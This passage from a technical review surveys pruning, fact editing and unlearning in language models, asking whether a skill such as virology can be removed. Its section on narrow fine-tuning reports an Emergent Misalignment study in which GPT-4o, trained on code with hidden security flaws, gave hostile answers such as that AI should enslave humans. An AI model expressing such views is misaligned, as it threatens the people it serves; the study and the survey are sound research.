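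In the main experiment, four groups had four bits each, so the composite task required the parity of 16 bits scattered among 64. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the four simple tasks and the composite task together, and 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks they trained on the composite task alone did. The researchers suggest that the successful networks compute the four simple parities in one layer and combine them in the next. Networks with one hidden layer, which have no second layer for the combining step, learned the task more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded.

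If the networks do work this way, a developer could remove the combining step and keep the simple skills, but removing the simple skills would destroy the composite one. Virology may have a similar one-way dependence on general biology. However, Michaud and colleagues describe their task as fairly contrived and point out that people can train some specialized systems, such as self-driving cars, without a broad collection of text.

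### Pruning for one skill

Next, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two composite tasks, A and B, along with the simple tasks that each depends on. A and B used different input bits, so the two tasks did not require shared neurons. The researchers then pruned the networks by permanently removing neurons, starting with those whose removal changed the loss on A the least. Afterwards, they trained the remaining neurons on A for 1,000 steps, too few to learn A from scratch.

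If A and B used separate neurons, pruning for A should have eliminated B. The researchers pruned as much as they could while still being able to restore A to 98% accuracy, but they could often recover some of B as well, because some neurons mattered to both. The amount of entanglement varied with the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning for A did remove B for good. So whether a skill is removable can depend on chance, even when the data and architecture are the same. Gradient routing, which a later section covers, is a training method meant to make chosen skills removable.

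A penalty during further training worked better. The researchers trained the networks on A alone while minimizing

L + λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²),

where L is the loss on A, each group g contains all the weights into and out of one neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root makes it worthwhile to shrink all the weights of an unneeded neuron to zero together, instead of making many neurons slightly weaker. Weights that served only B did nothing to reduce the loss on A, so the penalty eliminated them. Afterwards the researchers could prune more neurons without losing A, and they could not recover B at any level of pruning.

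This method suits a developer who wants to keep only one skill. To remove only virology, the developer would have to train on data covering everything else the model can do, because the penalty would also weaken any ability missing from that data.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to reduce larger networks to one skill. Pruning a general network to recognize only even handwritten digits took fewer examples than training a small network from scratch or teaching a small network to imitate the general one. They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to predict Python code. Pruning followed by further training was again the most efficient approach.

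Pruning the components that attribution scores ranked as least important for Python did less harm at first than pruning random ones, but after a moderate amount of further training, the two methods did equally well. In one comparison, the researchers removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions. By the time the selectively pruned model had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one had reached 1.301.

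This suggests that the model had no compact set of Python neurons, but inaccurate scores may also partly explain the result. The neuron scores matched the measured effects of ablation fairly well, with a correlation of 0.80 between the logarithms of the two. For residual stream dimensions, the correlation was only 0.05, so those scores were almost useless for predicting the effects of ablation. Michaud and colleagues also didn't test the pruned models on anything besides Python, so their language-model results concern what it takes to keep a skill and provide little evidence about whether other skills disappeared.

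### Removing one skill and keeping the rest

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, had earlier pruned models for the purpose our developer has in mind. They tried to remove the ability to write code from models that are now several generations old. For each neuron n they calculated

score(n) = I_forget(n) / (I_retain(n) + ε),

where I is the neuron's average absolute activation on code (the forget set) or on general text (the retain set), and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activation of 2 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 20. One with an average of 2 on both scores about 1, so the method leaves it alone for longer. They removed the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores and repeated.

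In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, removing enough parts to cut accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by about 20%. When the loss on general text was limited to 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, as one would expect if programming languages share mechanisms.

Dropout is a training method that switches off random neurons at each step. Pochinkov and Schoots found that skills were easier to separate in the three model families trained with dropout than in the one trained without it. They had expected dropout to spread each skill over redundant neurons, making it harder to remove.

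The method fared worse in a later comparison. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, used it on newer models to remove either grade-school mathematics or Python while keeping the other. It removed mathematics and kept Python. But when the researchers tried to remove Python and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense even with just 0.01% of the neurons pruned. The researchers suspect that the two skills share neurons, which would agree with the damage to mathematics that Armstrong and colleagues found. The retain set may also have contributed, because the score protected only neurons that were active on mathematics problems, whereas Pochinkov and Schoots had used a broad sample of text.

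Li and colleagues proposed an alternative that adjusts neurons without removing them. They recorded each neuron's input before its nonlinear function, with mean μ_f and standard deviation σ_f on the skill to forget, and μ_r and σ_r on the skill to keep. If a value v looks more typical of the skill to forget, the method will usually replace it with

v′ = μ_r − σ_r (v − μ_f)/σ_f.

A value one standard deviation above the forget mean becomes one standard deviation below the retain mean. This did less harm to general knowledge than pruning because the neuron keeps working on other inputs. But making a model forget German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also made it noticeably worse at one or more of the other languages.

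Their most selective method blocks a skill without removing any part of the model. It draws a box around the activations that the unwanted skill typically produces, and if a new activation falls inside the box, the model stops and prints a message that the query is not valid. For most skills, this cut performance on the target by more than 80% and on other tests by less than 10%. It works because mathematics and programming questions produce distinguishable activations, whether or not the two skills use separate neurons. The skill stays in the parameters, so anyone who has the model's weights can restore it by deleting the check.

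### Separating memory from reasoning

All of these methods need examples of the skill to remove. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) instead divides a model's weights according to how widely the model uses them. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights move in a given direction. The loss on a memorized passage is very sensitive to a few directions, but these directions differ between passages, so averaging over many texts reduces the curvature in each one.

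Suppose each of 1,000 passages has its own direction, with a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the others. Each direction's curvature, averaged over all the passages, is then 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 1 on every passage averages 1, ten times as much. High average curvature therefore indicates weights shared across many inputs, and low average curvature indicates weights that matter to few inputs or none.

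The full table of curvatures is too large to compute, so the researchers used an approximation. For a weight matrix W, let A be the average of aaᵀ, where a is the list of activations entering the matrix, and let G be the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient at its output. If uᵢ is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ, and vⱼ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, then W is a sum of pieces

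(uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ,

and the curvature of each piece is approximately λᵢμⱼ. The researchers kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two MLP matrices in each of three late layers of a 7-billion-parameter model.

The original model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages word for word, and the edited model could recite 3.4%. The edited model could also recite only 16.1% of a separate set of famous quotations. After a rival method that learned from examples of what to forget, the model could still recite 6.0% of the training passages and 60.0% of the quotations. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

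Other abilities suffered to very different degrees.

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Arithmetic was more fragile than one might expect of a reasoning skill. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model reasoned exactly as before and correctly found 80 and 160, but then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized many sums, or that precise calculation may need directions in the weights that little else uses.

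The researchers also measured how strongly each task's activations engaged the discarded directions. Arithmetic engaged them more than ordinary text did, and questions with a supplied source engaged them less than memorized passages did. This supports the claim that the tasks rely on different parts of the weights. The effects of the removal alone could also mean that arithmetic simply needs more of the same machinery than logic does.

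The edit separates weights by how widely they are used, not by subject. Accuracy hardly changed on kinds of facts that appear often in training, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. Bullinaria's damaged networks also lost infrequent items first. If the method were applied to virology, it would probably erase obscure facts about viruses along with obscure facts about everything else, and leave the reasoning that the model could use to work out some of them again.

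### Backups and neurons that everything needs

Pochinkov and Schoots recalculated their scores after each round because of self-repair. They cite a 2023 study by McGrath and others, which observed that when a researcher removes one part of a model, a backup part often takes over without further training. Later components read the residual stream, and some may respond differently when an earlier contribution is missing.

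Self-repair can mislead anyone who ablates components one at a time. If either of two neurons is enough to produce an answer, zeroing one changes nothing because the other compensates. Both then look unimportant, even though zeroing both destroys the ability. Recalculating each neuron's importance after every removal can expose the backup, which becomes important once the other neuron is gone. In Pochinkov and Schoots's experiments, this worked only slightly better than removing all the neurons at once, so backups were probably not their main difficulty.

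Further training makes recovery easier still. Bullinaria notes that damaged networks can relearn quickly because the surviving connections still carry much of the information.

At the other extreme, some neurons are almost irreplaceable. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that were among the most active on four prompts covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and a multilingual task. They counted every row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found 90 "keystone neurons", or 0.0072% of the total. Zeroing them reduced the score on all four benchmarks to zero. Zeroing 90 random neurons lowered accuracy on the general-knowledge test only from 71.3% to 70.6%.

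The keystone neurons do more than supply a constant, because the scores still fell to zero when Ji and colleagues fixed each one at its average value. The set also depends little on the choice of prompts, since different groups of prompts yielded nearly the same neurons.

Ji and colleagues describe the result as a collapse of all capabilities, which may be too strong. The general-knowledge test is multiple-choice, so a model that had only lost its knowledge should still get some answers right by guessing. A score of exactly zero suggests that the model stopped producing answers that could be scored. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing 126 keystone neurons also reduced every benchmark score to zero, but perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. That model could still predict text reasonably well, so much of its knowledge was probably intact.

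If neurons were ranked only by their importance to virology, these would come near the top and could be mistaken for neurons specific to virology. Removing them would stop the model from answering questions about viruses, along with every other kind of question. Li and colleagues did not check for such neurons, but they might also explain why removing 0.01% of neurons was enough to wreck the models in that study.

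### How these results fit with the maps

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) found largely separate circuits for language and arithmetic in five models. Task type explained more of the similarity between circuits than wording did. Han and colleagues found that ablating a task's top neurons barely reduced performance in other domains. The pruning results are compatible with these findings because the experiments measured different things.

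Han and colleagues' main ablations affected 0.1% of MLP neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2% in each round, and Michaud and colleagues removed half or more. Han and colleagues' tests with longer lists of neurons showed that larger removals do more harm to other domains.

How separate an ability looks also depends on how the task is defined. Comparing two prompts that differ by one number isolates a single calculation, whereas predicting a Python document takes much of a model's general ability because the document contains English comments, names and arithmetic. Abilities that look alike on one measure can differ on another. Han and colleagues put arithmetic and logic in the same domain, but the curvature edit harmed arithmetic and left logic mostly intact. The two may share many neurons, while arithmetic may also need directions in the weights that few other tasks use.

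Further training can erase a difference that a map correctly shows, as it did with the attribution scores for Python. A map describes the network as it is, so a developer cannot use it to judge how easily someone could restore a missing part.

Maps also tend to list the components that distinguish a task, rather than all the components it depends on. Keystone neurons would probably score low in a comparison of paired prompts, because their activations are strong but vary little. Even the components that two lesions share may not account for the effects of either lesion. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's language resemble that of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. The search used two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich. The sets for the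 two tasks had some heads in common, but removing only those heads never produced the intended impairment. Only one of the 18 sets compared worked on both tasks.

Removing a capability can involve far fewer neurons than extracting it. Suppose virology needs 1,000 neurons, and medicine also needs 950 of them. A map of only the 50 that medicine doesn't need would make the two capabilities look completely separate, and zeroing those 50 might stop the model from answering questions about viruses while leaving medicine intact. But someone who wanted a small model that knew only virology would have to keep all 1,000. And because a developer removing virology has to leave the other 950 in place for medicine, anyone who retrained the model to restore virology would need to replace only the missing 50.

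## Editing facts and other narrow changes

Model editing changes a single fact in a language model by rewriting some of its weights, without removing any neurons. For example, an edit might make the model complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris", ideally leaving its other behavior unchanged. Editing therefore tests whether the model has what Ramsey and colleagues called propositional modularity, the ability to gain or lose beliefs one at a time.

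### Finding and rewriting one fact

The best-known editing methods first locate a fact in the network and then edit the weights there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for locating facts, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for editing them.

Causal tracing runs a model three times on the same prompt. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used it to trace the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The first run saves all the activations. The second adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" to obscure which building the prompt is about. In this example, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The third run keeps the noise but restores one saved activation, at one token and one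 layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries much of the information needed to predict it.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream in one middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, but restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6.

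They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model store facts as keys and values. The key is the list of neuron activations in such a layer, k, and the value is the layer's output, Wk, where W is the matrix that turns the activations into the output. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the building, and the value contains what the layer has memorized about it. Attention heads in later layers copy the building's location to the end of the prompt.

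To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes the key k_e by averaging the neurons' activations over 50 short random texts that end with the building's name. It then searches for a value v_e that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes W so that k_e retrieves v_e and the values of other keys change as little as possible. The solution is

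W′ = W + (v_e − W k_e)(C⁻¹k_e)ᵀ / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e).

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys collected from Wikipedia text, so C records how heavily the model's usual keys use each combination of neurons. Multiplying both sides by k_e gives W′k_e = v_e, as required. The change is "rank one", meaning it is one column multiplied by one row, but it usually alters nearly every entry of W. No single weight holds the edited fact, as we would expect from Smolensky's account of belief.

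ROME worked well on the tests of the time. Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, each into a fresh copy of the model. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases on the original prompt and in 96.4% on paraphrases. For similar subjects whose correct answer was still the old one, it gave the old answer a higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts reduced that figure to 40.4%. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, a mistake it had also made before the edit.

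### How an edit changes other facts

The formula for W′ also gives the side effects. Write δ = v_e − W k_e for the change that the developer wants. If k_i is the key of some other fact, its value changes by

(W′ − W)k_i = p δ, where p = (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_i) / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e).

The other fact therefore changes by a fraction p of the amount the edited fact does, from no change when p is 0 to an equal change when p is 1.

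Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the model's keys use the first heavily and the second lightly, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edited fact has the key (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k_e is (0.25, 1), and the denominator of p is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. A fact with the key (1, 0) has p = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and a fact with the key (0, 1) has p = 1/1.25 = 0.8. If the edit has size 10, their values move by 2 and 8. Without C, both would move by 5. Including C shifts the damage away from the neuron that most facts use, but does not eliminate it.

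Suppose a developer makes 1,000 edits of size 10, and each has an overlap of only 0.02 with a fact that should stay the same. Each edit then shifts that fact's value by 0.2. If all these shifts are in the same direction, perhaps because each edit changes a building's location to Paris, they total 200. If their directions are random, they partly cancel, and the total is typically about √1000 × 0.2 ≈ 6.3, or 63% of the size of a deliberate edit. After 10,000 such edits, it would be about 20, twice the size of a deliberate edit.

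*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives this sum for a series of edits and measures p in 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers calculated p in every layer for every pair of 128 facts that all the models could recall. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some that were not. The values were more concentrated around zero in larger models. Repeated ROME edits to GPT-J lowered its confidence in unrelated facts until it could no longer recall them.

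Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason that long series of edits fail. Their formula shows that some overlap is enough to cause damage, but the overlap need not come from a shortage of dimensions. Related facts may have similar keys because the model uses their similarity, as Prieto and colleagues found for words that occur together. Hu and colleagues also say that the interference grows in proportion to the number of edits, which is true only if the edits mostly push in the same direction.

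Their most striking examples probably have a simpler cause: the paired names end in the same token. In GPT-J's first layer, p was 1.00 for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", and also for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit there that made French the native language of one man would do the same to the other. Hu and colleagues read each key at the last token of the name. GPT-J runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so the first MLP has received no information from earlier tokens, and names with the same last token should have identical keys there. Editors usually work in later layers, where the key can reflect the whole name, so the small overlaps are a better guide to the damage their edits cause.

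### Confining edits to unused directions

MEMIT, a successor to ROME from the same group, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It balances the accuracy of the new facts against the disturbance to a sample of old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts edits to directions that the old facts do not use, in an attempt to avoid this compromise.

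Let the columns of K₀ be the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so these facts keep their values. To find such updates, AlphaEdit calculates the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and keeps those with eigenvalues close to zero, along which the sampled keys have almost no component. It then projects every update onto these directions. Among the remaining updates, it looks for a small one that fits the new facts and changes earlier edits little.

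In the two-neuron example, protecting the key (1, 0) limits the edit to the second neuron. The protected fact no longer moves, but the fact with the key (0, 1) now moves by the full 10 instead of 8. Protecting some facts can therefore increase the damage to facts outside the sample. The protection is also approximate, because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice and Fang and colleagues treat everything up to 0.01 as zero.

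AlphaEdit was still a clear improvement on MEMIT. After 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, in batches of 100, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. But the share of neighboring subjects for which it preferred the correct answer fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT.

Suresh and Hariharan repeated these experiments and extended them to 10,000 edits in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026). The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the right answer, which for edited facts is the new one.

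| Number of edits | Llama3-8B, edited facts | Llama3-8B, neighbors | GPT-J, edited facts | GPT-J, neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 89.5 | 15.7 | 83.4 |
| 2,000 | 99.3 | 69.0 | 99.8 | 75.7 |
| 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| 10,000 | 69.4 | 52.9 | 97.8 | 62.2 |

At 5,000 edits, both models chose between the old and new answers at about chance. GPT-J's score later recovered, which is strange, and Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. Llama3-8B did not recover its general abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. It also got worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones that sound dangerous. A developer who tried to overwrite virology one fact at a time could easily need this many edits.

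How well the method works also depends on the model's architecture. It worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, where 2,000 edits lowered the neighbor score only from 84.0% to 80.0%. It had almost no effect on Phi-3, and Gemma-2 ranked the new answer above the old one only 45% of the time. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP before adding it to the residual stream, which may break the assumption that a change to W simply adds to the stream.

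### Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

Hase and colleagues tested, fact by fact, whether facts are stored where tracing finds them. ROME's success had seemed to confirm this, because the layer it edits was chosen from averaged tracing results. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly, then used ROME to edit each one in different layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range where ROME and MEMIT normally edit this model.

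Knowing where tracing placed a fact barely helped predict where an edit would succeed. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. In layer 6, the layer usually edited, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there.

These two percentages leave tracing little chance to be useful. ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance presumably comes from failures in the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT, two forms of fine-tuning, and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variance. That left much more for tracing results to explain, but they accounted for at most a further 3.2%.

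Tracing may still be right about where the information is. It measures which activations carry a fact while the model reads a prompt, whereas an edit succeeds if it changes the final answer, which it can do by overriding what other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. The Space Needle's location could then be in layer 17, and an edit in layer 6 could still make the model answer "Paris".

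A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited weights. The result also doesn't show that facts are spread over the whole network, since a fact could have one location and still be easy to override from elsewhere. An edit that only overrides the old association may leave it in the weights, which is a drawback for a developer who wants to remove the knowledge.

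The study covers two older models and short English prompts about simple facts. Tracing might be more useful for other kinds of knowledge.

### What follows from an edited fact

If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would be in France, visitors would pay for tickets in euros, and Seattle's iconic landmark would be something else. Meng and colleagues noticed that using ROME to change the Space Needle's location does not change which landmark GPT associates with Seattle. GPT stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is in Seattle," so changing both takes two edits.

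Researchers call the effects of an edit on other facts ripple effects. Some are desirable, because the other fact should change too, and the rest are damage. RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen and others published in 2024, tests whether about 5,000 edits also change the facts that depend on them. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that edit weights got fewer than half of these dependent facts right. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, which suggests that the models could often infer the dependent facts, but that editing the weights did not store the new fact in a form they could reason with.

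The problem also appears in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of always writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that two such models scored only 0.33 and 0.50 on the logical consequences of facts that two versions of MEMIT had both edited successfully. These figures come from small samples.

These failures are related to what Fodor called isotropy, the idea that any belief may be relevant to any other. If so, nobody can list in advance everything that should change when one fact does. ROME and its successors write one association into the weights without working out what follows from it. The comparison with Fodor is limited, because he was describing how a mind decides what to believe, and an edit bypasses that process. A model may also infer the consequences later, when someone asks about them, if it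 retrieves the edited fact while answering.

An edit meant to erase a fact can fail for the same reason, because the model can still derive the fact from others that the edit leaves in place.

Meanwhile, edits do change facts that have no logical connection with them. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these changes before editing. For each fact, they recorded the model's residual stream in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject, and measured how similar these vectors were for pairs of facts. They tested 1,000 pairs with five editing methods and three models. The more similar the two vectors were, the more an edit to one fact changed the model's output on the other, with rank correlations of about 0.70 to 0.92. They chose the pairs to cover a wide range of effect sizes, so the correlations for random pairs would probably be lower.

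This is roughly what we would expect from the formula for p, because similar vectors in the residual stream tend to produce similar keys. An edit spreads to facts whose subjects the model represents similarly, whether or not those facts are logically related to the edited one. It doesn't change the model's answer about a consequence looked up under a different key, such as Seattle's best-known landmark. An edited fact is therefore not encapsulated, but it isn't properly connected to the rest of the model's knowledge either.

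Some edits may tie a subject to a word without teaching the model any claim about the subject. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes edits that either assert or deny a statement of the form "XX is YY". The model tended to answer "YY" whether the edit used "is" or "is not", and regardless of which one the test question used.

### Tests closer to ordinary use

Many of the high scores for editing come from tests that help the model. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct a model's wrong answers, then asked the same questions again in the normal way. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success rate was 38.5%, while earlier work had reported about 96%. ROME, one of the six methods, reached 58.5%.

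The usual tests give the model the correct answer token by token, check only whether it predicts each next token, and cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an edited model was asked when April Fools' Day ends and should have answered "April 1st". It wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd, which counts as correct if the text stops after two words. In one comparison on Llama-3-8B, letting the model write until it stopped by itself lowered ROME's score from 95.4% to 47.8%.

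The results were much worse after 1,000 consecutive edits. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. A form of fine-tuning did best, averaging 40.5% across three models, but it ruined most of the models' answers to unrelated questions. GRACE, which keeps its corrections in an added module, left unrelated answers unchanged but got no more than 2.2% of the edited questions right. None of the six methods could both add the new facts and preserve the old ones. Changing the batch size did not solve the problem. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT did best with all the edits in a single batch and the fine-tuning method with one edit at a time, but neither reached 30% for 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit was not among the methods tested.

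The tests for damage have weaknesses too. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines ZsRE, a standard set of questions for checking that unrelated facts survive an edit. Before any editing, Llama3-8B agreed with the expected answer on only 33% of these questions. Its score on the usual token-by-token measure was 40.6% on the questions where it agreed and 37.6% on the rest. A score that differs so little between facts a model knows and facts it doesn't will barely change when the model loses a fact. Llama3-8B's ZsRE score was 31.9% before 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit and 32.6% after, which is therefore weak evidence that the model's knowledge survived. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's full output probabilities before and after an edit, which requires no list of correct answers.

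### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can also change far more than the examples cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The training did not have this effect when users in the examples said they needed the insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about the intentions behind the answers, as well as how to write flawed code.

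A few directions can produce this change. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced it in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by training only nine rank-one adapters. Each adapter adds the product of one column and one row to a weight matrix, as a ROME edit does. Six of the adapters contributed to misalignment in general, and two contributed mainly to misalignment on the subject of the training data. They also took a single direction from the activations of one misaligned model and deleted it from other versions trained on different data, which removed most of their misaligned behavior.

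The size of a weight change is therefore a poor predictor of how much behavior it will affect. A ROME edit acts mainly when one name appears in the input, whereas the general adapters presumably respond to something present in most conversations.

These experiments concern dispositions more than capabilities. GPT-4o could already write insecure code and hostile text, and the training made it more likely to do so. The results suggest that one disposition can affect behavior in many subjects, but they don't show that knowledge of different subjects is shared in the same way. Fine-tuning a model to refuse questions about virology would also change a disposition, so the knowledge would probably remain, and the refusals could spread to medicine.

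## Unlearning a domain after training

A domain such as virology contains too many facts to edit one at a time. Unlearning methods instead train the model further so that it does worse on a whole forget set. Most combine a forgetting term with a retention term and differ mainly in the forgetting term.

### Three ways to make a model forget

Gradient ascent reverses the direction of the ordinary training update. It moves the parameters along the gradient of the loss on the forget set, θ ← θ + η∇L_F, so the model gives that text a lower probability. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used it to make models forget particular passages, and the larger models lost little or none of their general ability.

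On more demanding tasks, gradient ascent can wreck the model because the loss on a token has no upper limit. Each hundredfold drop in the token's probability adds about 4.6 to the loss. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed with a simple classifier that the push on the parameters stays about as strong after the classifier has stopped giving the right answer. In language models, general performance soon fell to zero and the output turned into gibberish, which the paper calls catastrophic collapse.

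Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), pushes less as forgetting proceeds. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to an answer in the forget set, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimizes the average of

(2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive constant. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). If β is 1, this factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. In a simplified setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps with gradient ascent, but only logarithmically with NPO.

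Both methods were tested on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retention term preserved most of its other abilities and passed a statistical comparison with a model that had never learned about those authors. The model trained this way answered questions about the forgotten authors fluently but wrongly.

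Gradient ascent and NPO both depend only on the model's output probabilities. Training can lower these by changing any step between a stored fact and the answer, and neither objective favors erasing the fact itself. In the toy network of Samanta and colleagues, restoring a single parameter brought back much of a suppressed feature. NPO also nearly stops changing the model once an answer has become unlikely, regardless of what information remains in it.

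Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations instead. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write its two terms as

L_forget = Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖² and L_retain = Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²,

averaged over texts from the forget set and the retain set. Here h(t) is the activation vector for token t in one chosen layer, h₀(t) is the same vector in the original model, u is a random direction and c sets the length. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) notes that the random target is fixed in advance. Every token in a virology text is therefore pushed toward the same meaningless vector, while other text should produce the same activations as before.

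*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version of this method. It used the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and likewise for other keywords, instead of a random direction. Only the weights of three neighboring layers were changed, so any facts stored in the other layers survived. The later layers stopped receiving the signals they would need to use those facts. A network can satisfy both terms by learning to recognize virology and scramble its activations when it does.

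The WMDP benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. In Zephyr-7B, the early version of RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where random guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

RMU is less reliable than these figures suggest. Atil and colleagues tried it on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and scored each by multiplying a measure of forgetting by a measure of retained knowledge. Mistral-7B's score rose from 0.28 to 0.40, but the other three changed by at most 0.01. The method suited toxic language even less, where the objective they had designed for hazardous knowledge lowered toxicity by only 2 to 3%. An objective aimed at a separate toxicity direction in each of several layers lowered it by 6 to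 24%. How a model represents something evidently affects which objective can suppress it.

### How far the damage spreads

Li and colleagues ran into the same problem as our developer. Their method left Zephyr-7B's score on college biology largely intact but greatly reduced its score on MMLU's virology questions, which cover introductory material that the researchers wanted to keep. They had collected ordinary biology papers as the retain set, but forgetting worked better with general Wikipedia text, because training on text too similar to the forget set restored the unwanted knowledge. The retain text most likely to preserve a model's medical knowledge may therefore also be the most likely to restore its knowledge of virology.

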